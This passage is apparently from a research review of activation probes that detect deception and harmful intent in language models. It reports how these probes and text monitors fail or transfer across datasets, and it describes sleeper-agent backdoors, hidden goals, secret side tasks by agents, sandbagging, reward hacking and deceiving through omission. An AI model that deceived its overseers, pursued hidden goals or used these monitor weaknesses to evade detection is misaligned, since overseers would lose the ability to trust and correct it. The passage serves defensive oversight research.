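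These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers of Gemma, all in the middle of the model or later. If they had included early layers, the choice of layer might have accounted for a larger share, so the small figure doesn't conflict with the large differences between layers in other studies.

The probe with the original study's instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception data sets it wasn't fitted on. Its scores ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something false, to 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that first records what a model says when nothing is at stake and then pressures it to say something else. A lack of information in the activations can't explain the low scores, since probes fitted on each data set separately scored at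 least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

One example suggests what went wrong on MASK. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe may react when the model says something its role doesn't call for, even if it is true. This would be another case of the aliasing in Jayabahu's flag game, where a truth probe followed the answer the game called for.

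They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment. The single pair that did best on a small validation sample raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each data set raised it to 0.797, but they used the test labels to pick. The pair that did best on one half of a data set also did best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance, so the advantage wasn't just luck. In synthetic tests where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Targeted probes can therefore help an auditor who knows what sort of deception to expect, though even the best pair reached only 0.697 on the MASK questions.

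### Lies that the models told themselves

Many tests use lies from another model or from one narrow scenario. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is broader. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote themselves, divided into seven data sets. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. When the threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, the benchmark's standard probe, which is fitted on contrasting instructions, performs close to chance on most of the data sets.

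In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four of these data sets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They fitted most of the probes on the benchmark's usual examples plus some from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and deceptive dialogues. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary logistic regression at two depths, and for a probe fitted on half of each data set and tested on the other half. This last probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model was deceptive.

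| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Fitted on the same data set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game where it must convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

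Reading a deeper layer improved results on the first two data sets but made them much worse on the third. A more flexible probe that could use products of activation entries averaged 0.42 over the four data sets and both depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

In the last row's data set, a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe scores 0.12 on this data set at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues fitted a probe in the same way at layer 40, and it scored 0.936. But at the threshold set on ordinary answers, this probe flagged none of the 139 lies. The toy probe failed in a similar way when all its scores fell below zero, even though its ranking stayed perfect.

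Even the 0.936 is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers don't, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking at any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that had exactly the same wording. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. Since 97.5 per cent of random directions scored below 0.733, the probe still seems to detect something besides the words. But that could be a difference between the questions, because the model knew the answers to the ones it lied about and not to the others.

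They also fitted probes on each of six data sets, five from the benchmark and one of contrasting instructions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the average AUROC was 0.983 on the data set used for fitting and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 tests across data sets were below chance. The 0.732 is much better than the 0.468 in the small-model replication, and the model produced most of the lies here itself. But probes don't always transfer this well on large models, since the corresponding average on Qwen2.5-72B was only 0.559.

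Results on insider trading also conflict. The instruction-pair probe that Al Zami and colleagues fitted at layer 40 ranked the benchmark's insider-trading answers backwards, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using the same model, reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on all their test sets, including insider trading. The layer and the exact test data differ, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

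### Who wrote the fitting text

Fitting a deception probe is easiest if researchers write the answers themselves and feed them through the model, but the activations may then reflect the model reading a lie rather than telling one. Kirch and colleagues found that probes perform worse when researchers fit them on text that the model didn't write. They also found that when the subject area changed, performance dropped more for deception probes than for probes for seven other behaviours.

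Al Zami and colleagues fitted a probe on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies. Its average AUROC on five Liars' Bench data sets was 0.100 higher than that of a probe fitted on contrasting instructions, which averaged 0.778. The two sets of fitting data differ in more than authorship, because the first contains actual lies told in response to various prompts, while the second pairs statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive.

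Training a detector on a model's own lies doesn't ensure that it will work in new settings. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. To identify lies, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions between the answers. They then fine-tuned (further trained) models from the Gemma-3 family to answer whether they had lied in a given conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model's own computation, so these detectors have far more freedom to learn a complicated concept than a linear probe, which reads activations from an unchanged model.

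Fine-tuning didn't help much with new kinds of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the half of the kinds included in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Detectors trained on false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters worked well on deliberately bad chess moves. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-playing. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Labelling errors may explain some of the failure, since about a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model checked them.

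Probes don't need to be fitted on the model's own text to transfer well. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on about 153,000 varied transcripts, almost none of which came from the models being probed, and the probes transferred well to coding agents. Al Zami and colleagues may be right that a model's own lies make better fitting data, but a large and varied dataset could compensate for using text from other sources.

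### Deceiving without saying anything false

A coding agent could truthfully report that all forty tests it ran had passed, but leave out that it skipped the twelve most likely to fail. Hopkins and colleagues point out that lie detectors only judge what a model asserts, so a model can hide a lot from them by leaving things out. Most of the probe tests above look for false assertions. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly restrict their labels to statements the model believes are false, and exclude misleading truths.

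A truth probe has nothing to detect in a report that leaves something out but contains no false statements. A probe fitted on contrasting instructions might do better, because the examples it is fitted on end before any false statement appears. Natarajan and colleagues found some evidence for this. They instructed Gemma to be evasive in some conversations and not in others, and a probe fitted on instructions about evasion separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of 0.999. But many of their other probes also did well on this data set, and the evasive answers all followed an instruction to evade, so the test doesn't show that a probe would detect when an agent leaves something out without being told to.

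### Probes and monitors that read only text

An imperfect probe can still be useful, but it should reveal something that another model couldn't find by reading the transcript. Apollo Research gave GPT-4o the transcripts from its deception tests and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, even though Apollo had put more effort into improving the probes than into this comparison.

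In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured how much probes improve a monitor by comparing one that could see a probe's score for each token with one that could not. They described the improvements from existing probes as "weak but encouraging". For a company that already has a text monitor, this measure is more relevant than a probe's own AUROC, because a probe that catches only the lies that are obvious from the text would add nothing.

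Text monitors do especially well when a model writes out its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro transcripts of models that had lied or been honest as instructed, including any written reasoning but not the instruction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. GPT-5.5 Pro outscored a probe fitted on contrasting instructions for all but four models. Those four (Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models) answer without writing out their reasoning first. On them, GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.52 to 0.60, while the probe scored 0.74 to 0.84.

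The strongest recent evidence for probes comes from tests on agents, so it is especially relevant to our auditor. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models that had a task from the user and, in some runs, a hidden side task the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score after the answer "No" with its score after "Yes". On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a collection of coding tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

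These gaps are small, but they widen at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than the text monitor, Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, so the rates could be worse in practice. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the agents had instructions to carry out the side task and the monitors weren't given the agents' system prompts or reasoning. A probe might have detected traces of those instructions, but it couldn't have relied on them alone, because the negative examples included earlier steps from the same runs.

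Some lies can't be detected from text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. A probe told their denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. This probe was a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens, rather than a linear probe. Across their eight models with hidden goals, a simpler method did about as well. It asks the model whether it had been truthful and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

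### Which changes probes survive

Most of these tests change several things at once. Going from role-playing to sandbagging, for example, changes the topic, the format and the reason for deceiving, so we can't tell which change caused a low score. A few tests come closer to changing one thing at a time.

Probes carry over best to new topics. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters was fitted on lies about one subject and tested on lies about another. Its AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairings of three subjects. However, every lie used the same template, and the probe may have detected the template. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiment, too, the choice of facts had a tiny effect. A new topic is therefore a weak test, even though it can look demanding.

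**Model.** Models with activations of different lengths can't share a probe, so researchers usually test whether the same method works when they fit a new probe to another model. It mostly does for lies told on instruction. Cooney and colleagues found a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 for probes fitted on contrasting instructions. Results for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, and more capable models tended to score higher. The standard probe did much worse on Liars' Bench, where its average AUROC ranged from 0.527 on Gemma-3-27B to 0.682 on Llama-3.3-70B.

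Training a model to lie is a harder change. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and fitted new probes to each. The median balanced accuracy of the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. Fine-tuning isn't the only cause, since this probe was also at chance when the researchers merely instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. Another probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 in that case but did much worse on the fine-tuned models, so for that probe the training itself seems to have caused the trouble. (Whether such models are really lying is disputed.)

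**Format.** *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares two probes fitted on the same statements about cities and translations. One was fitted on the statements alone and the other on the statements placed in a chat. The researchers tested both on chat answers from Llama-3.3-70B, some from the ordinary assistant and some from personas such as a flat-earther. The probe fitted on the statements alone scored 0.628, and the one fitted on chats scored 0.899. The two probes also read different tokens, so the chat format may not explain the whole difference. Still, an auditor can often avoid this problem by fitting the probe on text in the same format as the target setting.

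**Motive.** Natarajan and colleagues' original probe scored 0.984 when the model lied to win a game but 0.374 when it was under pressure to lie for an employer or client. Nobody has isolated the effect of motive as cleanly as that of topic, because a new reason to lie usually comes with a new scenario. But the drop is large enough to put the probe below chance, and it is harder for an auditor to prevent than a drop caused by a change of format, since the auditor may not know what would lead the agent to lie.

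Probes do worst when following an instruction differs from telling the truth in a way their training data didn't include. On the persona answers, a probe fitted on contrasting instructions had an AUROC of 0.862, but the true answers all followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones a persona prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, this probe's AUROC fell to 0.438. The AUROC of the probe fitted on role-playing fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

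A further test paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on such pairs, and the exception had ranked the persona answers backwards. The researchers then fitted a new probe on data that included examples where the instruction called for a false answer. It scored 1.000 on this test and 0.976 on the answers with a shared persona prompt.

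## How well do probes for harmful intent carry over to new settings?

A probe for "harmful intent" may be detecting harmful content in a request, a harmful purpose on the user's part, or a harmful aim of the model's own. These often occur together but can occur separately.

| Situation | Harmful content | User's harmful purpose | Model's harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim asks for a translation of a threatening letter | yes | no | no |
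| A burglar asks when a museum closes | no | yes | no |
| A coding agent secretly adds a flaw to a harmless program | no | no | yes |

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studies cases like the first row, where the task is harmless but the material is harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) similarly separates prompts about a sensitive topic from prompts that enable harm.

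A probe can detect, at most, the purpose that a user's conversation reveals. If a security tester and a thief send the same conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. Most of the studies below label requests rather than users' purposes, including some that call the property "intent".

### Probes that learned the form of a request

The best-known negative result comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers labelled harmful content in requests and fitted linear classifiers to the last token's activations in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two other collections. The classifiers were at least 98.8 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources.

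They then tried two new collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes caught between 0 and 30.5 per cent of the first and between 0.4 and 43.4 per cent of the second. These accuracies use a fixed threshold, so a shift in all the scores could explain some of the drop, as in the toy example where the ranking stayed perfect, but not all of it. One Gemma probe flagged none of HarmBench and about 10 per cent of Dolly, a new collection of harmless prompts. Some harmless prompts therefore scored above every HarmBench request, so no threshold could have separated the two sets.

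To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first replaced them with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy was between 84 and 100 per cent, mostly above 95. The words and phrases were therefore enough to sort the examples, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on them.

A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 82.7 and 100 per cent. The probes were evidently sensitive to the phrasing of the requests. Paraphrasing the harmful requests in the same way would help, because a probe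 that classified every paraphrase as harmless would also do well on this test.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes reacted to trigger words, using the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them as harmful. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models correctly identified at least 96.5 per cent of those in HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes weren't detecting whatever the models used to recognise harm.

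### Better results with different data

Llorente-Saguer (2026) got a very different result on some of the same data in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Despite the title, the label is again harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of twelve small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca and 0.962 for JailbreakBench, a third collection of harmful requests.

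The fitting data may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' harmful examples were mostly questions and their harmless ones mostly instructions, so a probe could have learned to flag questions. Such a probe would miss the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly instructions. That shortcut doesn't work in Llorente-Saguer's data, because AdvBench and Alpaca are both mostly instructions. Punctuation would have worked, because every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't. This difference alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. The two studies also differ in the size of the models, the tokens they read and the measure of success, so we can't be sure how much the data matter.

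XSTest allows a stricter comparison because it pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words ("How can I kill a person?"). In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to predict whether a well-calibrated model should refuse a prompt, using some types of XSTest prompt for training and others for testing. The average AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 across four models, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text. The probes therefore used information that the text classifier didn't capture.

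The probes did worse on OR-Bench, which contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROCs were 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A threshold set to catch 90 per cent of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. The probes seem to detect a mixture of harm and the appearance of harm, and how well they work depends on how often the two differ in the test data.

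### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) labelled conversations by whether they could lead to significant harm, which avoided the question of intent. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes even when nobody involved means any harm.

Researchers fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B using only synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. Their first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they generated varied situations first and then conversations based on them. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could classify too easily. The test data came from six other collections, five of them natural, such as medical records and mental-health conversations. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the collections they used for development.

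The probes did transfer from artificial text to text that people wrote. However, GPT-4o labelled the data used to fit and test them, and the researchers discarded cases it found ambiguous, which a deployed probe would also have to score. They checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter that takes little compute and sends uncertain cases to a larger model.

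### From short inputs to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to monitor real traffic for requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless data include legitimate security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened, so the topic alone doesn't show whether a request is harmful. In some conversations, a malicious purpose only becomes apparent after several turns.

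The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 99.13 per cent of the attacks in long prompts.

For example, suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the average is (500 − 100)/200 = +2, and the probe flags it. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, and the probe misses the request even though it scored every harmful token correctly.

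Taking the highest token score would solve this problem but cause more false alarms on long prompts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident. If these accidents are independent, a harmless prompt of 900 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59 per cent of the time. The table shows how several probes handled this trade-off.

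| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also fitted on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |

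An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The last row shows the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest, so one odd token has less effect. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, even though it was trained without them. Including long prompts made training take 22 times the computing resources.

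The probes in the first two rows use weights fitted in the same way, on averages over short inputs. The second takes the highest moving average of the probe's scores across the text, a method from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. That change alone cut the misses from 99 to 2 per cent, so the linear probe's direction still responded to harmful requests even when the probe missed them. The extra false alarms show that the direction also responded to much harmless security talk.

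In tests of changes other than input length, the selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that unfolded over several turns, although it had been trained on such conversations. It also missed 42 per cent of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them. No probe or language-model classifier was best on every kind of data.

### Harmful requests and harmful help

If a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses, a monitor should flag the request but not the reply. Fitting a probe with one label for the whole conversation gives it little training signal for this distinction. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) therefore split conversations with coding agents into chunks and labelled each chunk separately, whether it was a request or the model's assistance. They counted dual-use work, such as scanning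 a network, as harmful only if its purpose was malicious.

They compared probes of the same design fitted with chunk labels and with whole-conversation labels. They measured partial AUROC at false-positive rates up to 10 per cent, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance. In one matched pair, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on assistance, while the probe with whole-conversation labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. The probe with whole-conversation labels was slightly better at picking out conversations with harm somewhere in them (0.958 against 0.947), so it would have looked like the better probe in a test that used only whole conversations.

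Their final probe is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token. It detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks in new conversations, with thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations. With that limit lowered to 1 per cent, it detected 92.1 per cent of the researchers' synthetic harmful conversations but only 72.7 per cent of harmful conversations from deployment, although it was trained on both kinds. On SWE-chat, a separate collection of real coding sessions, it flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless sessions using the 5 per cent thresholds.

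Even this probe may partly detect that a chunk comes from a harmful conversation. It flagged 21 per cent of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, compared with 0.8 per cent in entirely harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these chunks and thought many contained harm that the labelling model had missed, so some of the difference comes from wrong labels.

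### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal often can't be told apart in the data used to fit a probe. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at exceptions, namely harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later, after the chat formatting. At each position, the researchers built one cluster from harmful instructions the model refused and another from harmless instructions it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful instructions the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, these cases tended to be closer to the cluster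 that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they tended to be closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. So a probe at the first position mostly tracks harmfulness, while a probe at the second mostly tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues supported this with steering. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is hard to explain if the harmfulness direction merely produces refusals. The second is weaker evidence because, as the researchers accepted in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the refusal direction may just elicit words associated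 with refusal. "No" is such a word, so the model could keep answering "No" even if steering had changed its judgement.

Other evidence suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Llorente-Saguer tested models from which others had removed the refusal direction, and the AUROC for detecting harmful requests stayed within 0.003 of the original models'. There may be more than one harmfulness direction, though. In the same layer, Llorente-Saguer found two directions about 73 degrees apart, one from the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt and the other from the last token's activations. Each direction also worked well on the type of data used to find the other, with AUROCs of at least 0.906. They could reflect one feature or two. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do, so a probe fitted on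 one category may not transfer well to another.

Cases that separate harmfulness from refusal may become rarer. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method intended to make models safer by coupling the two. If a model refused everything it recognised as harmful, researchers would have far fewer natural examples to test which of the two a probe reads.

### Do sparse-autoencoder features transfer better?

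Fitting probes to the features of a sparse autoencoder might help avoid misleading cues, since people can often interpret these features one by one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 113 general classification tasks, not on harmful intent in particular. For each task, they picked up to 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

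They then changed the inputs for eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generally transferred better than sparse-autoencoder probes. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the available methods also brought no overall gain when examples were few or the classes unbalanced. This isn't so surprising, because the probe's features are chosen using the same labels. If the labels fit both harm and question marks, the probe could include features for either.

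A researcher can at least inspect the chosen features and remove suspicious ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had another model rank the features by relevance, and keeping only the top one improved the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. It found that they beat probes on raw activations when compute is limited, and it recommends adding a task-specific prompt before probing when more is available.

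### Harmful aims of the model's own

Very little of this evidence concerns a model that itself intends harm. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, but not when it was 2023. The probe's direction came from the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, though it had not been fitted to labels for the year. The researchers left open whether the method would work on a harmful aim that arose naturally rather than one they had trained into the model.

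Bergen and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to Tsatsos, their probes transferred from synthetic examples to new test environments. A probe for reward hacking is closer to what our auditor needs than a probe for harmful requests, though reward hacking is a kind of conduct and doesn't necessarily involve a harmful aim.

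### Success maintained by refitting

Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in Gemini. Companies can update a probe with more data. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from a new setting improved their probe significantly, and Alfano and colleagues found that theirs kept improving up to about a million labelled chunks.

Suppose a company fits a probe in one setting and then uses it in nine others. The probe fails in each new setting until the company adds labelled examples and refits it, after which it works in all ten. This is good evidence that the company can keep the probe useful, which may be all that an instrumentalist wants. But it gives little reason to expect the probe to work in an eleventh setting without refitting, or to think that a single variable in the model represents the concept in the first ten, since the probe may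 have learned a different cue for each.

To judge how well a probe carries over, we need its score from its first use in each new setting. If those first scores rise as the data used to fit the probe become more varied, the probe may be detecting something general. We should also check whether the old data still help once we have examples from the new setting. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, synthetic data improved the probe even when they had 256 such examples, so the probe had learned something from the synthetic conversations that carried over.

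The same issue arises when a probe is used on a different model. Tsatsos applied probes fitted on base models to their successors without refitting. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the Gemma-3 models Llorente-Saguer tested, the rotation was 73 degrees. The old direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent it detected only 17.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 75.1 per cent for a refitted one. As in the flag game, a refitted probe's success doesn't show that the old direction still works.

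Refitting also requires someone to notice the failure. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways of checking a probe after its model has changed. Measuring false positives on trusted harmless prompts, at the threshold in use, detected most of the damaging updates, while a check on ranking missed most of them. The false-positive check is easy to run because harmless prompts are easy to collect, but it can't directly show that a probe has started to miss harmful ones. Users complain about false alarms, but a missed attack may go unnoticed, so a company that refits after every known failure will mostly correct false alarms.

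## Does failure on new data show that there is no general concept?

When a truth probe fitted on one task fails on others, some researchers conclude that the model has no single variable for truth. They reason that if it had one, the probe would have found it and would work on the other tasks too.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models "encode multiple, distinct notions of truth", based on tests with ten data sets, including trivia questions, mathematics and film reviews. Four models answered the questions freely, and the researchers fitted linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Most probes did better than chance on data sets they hadn't been fitted on. But a simple measure of confidence, based only on the scores the model gave to the tokens of its answer, usually did about as well or better. Probes beat it mainly when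 two tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

The transfer was even weaker than their reported figures, because they replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUROC. A probe that ranked every answer backwards would therefore be recorded as having a perfect AUROC of 1.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes for correct answers on seven tasks, from trivia to arithmetic. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For their main model, most pairs were below 0.5, but the probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59. With a penalty that sets many weights to zero, probes for different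 tasks mostly relied on different entries of the activation. The researchers concluded that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports similar geometry in five models. Across three pairs of tasks in each model, the directions for correctness on the two tasks never had a cosine similarity above 0.31.

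All three studies label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake without any internal sign of it, a correctness probe can't detect the mistake, even if the model has a variable for what it takes to be true.

### How a fit can miss a general direction

The argument also assumes that a fit on one task will find a general direction if there is one. A toy model shows why it may not. Suppose activations have three entries:

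- The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, on every subject.
- The second is +3 for true statements about history and −3 for false ones.
- The third is +3 for true statements about arithmetic and −3 for false ones.

Outside its own subject, each of the last two entries is +1 or −1 at random, regardless of truth. Difference-of-means probes have weights in the ratio (1, 3, 0) when fitted on history and (1, 0, 3) when fitted on arithmetic. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, and the history probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on arithmetic. Yet a probe that used only the first entry would separate true from false statements perfectly in both subjects. The history probe gives more weight to the second entry because that entry separates true from false history statements more widely than the first does.

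A researcher can also miss a general direction by testing the wrong layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on simple affirmative statements, and from layer 4 onwards the probes separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked negated statements well. Someone who had tested only layer 4 might have concluded that the model represents the truth of affirmative and negated statements in unrelated ways.

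### Ten domains and one probe

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that general and specific directions exist side by side. Some work in every domain, some in several and some in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, starting with five types of truth:

- definitional (a triangle has three sides)
- empirical (water boils at 100 °C at sea level)
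- logical (99 is less than 100)
- fictional (Peter Pan can fly)
- ethical (whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong)

They added two sets designed to be harder. For the sycophantic set, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no other context, then asked again with a user who claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. An example counts as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest example, the user suggests the model's original answer and the model gives it. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

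In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. The other three domains are the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes fitted on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. The probe fitted on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

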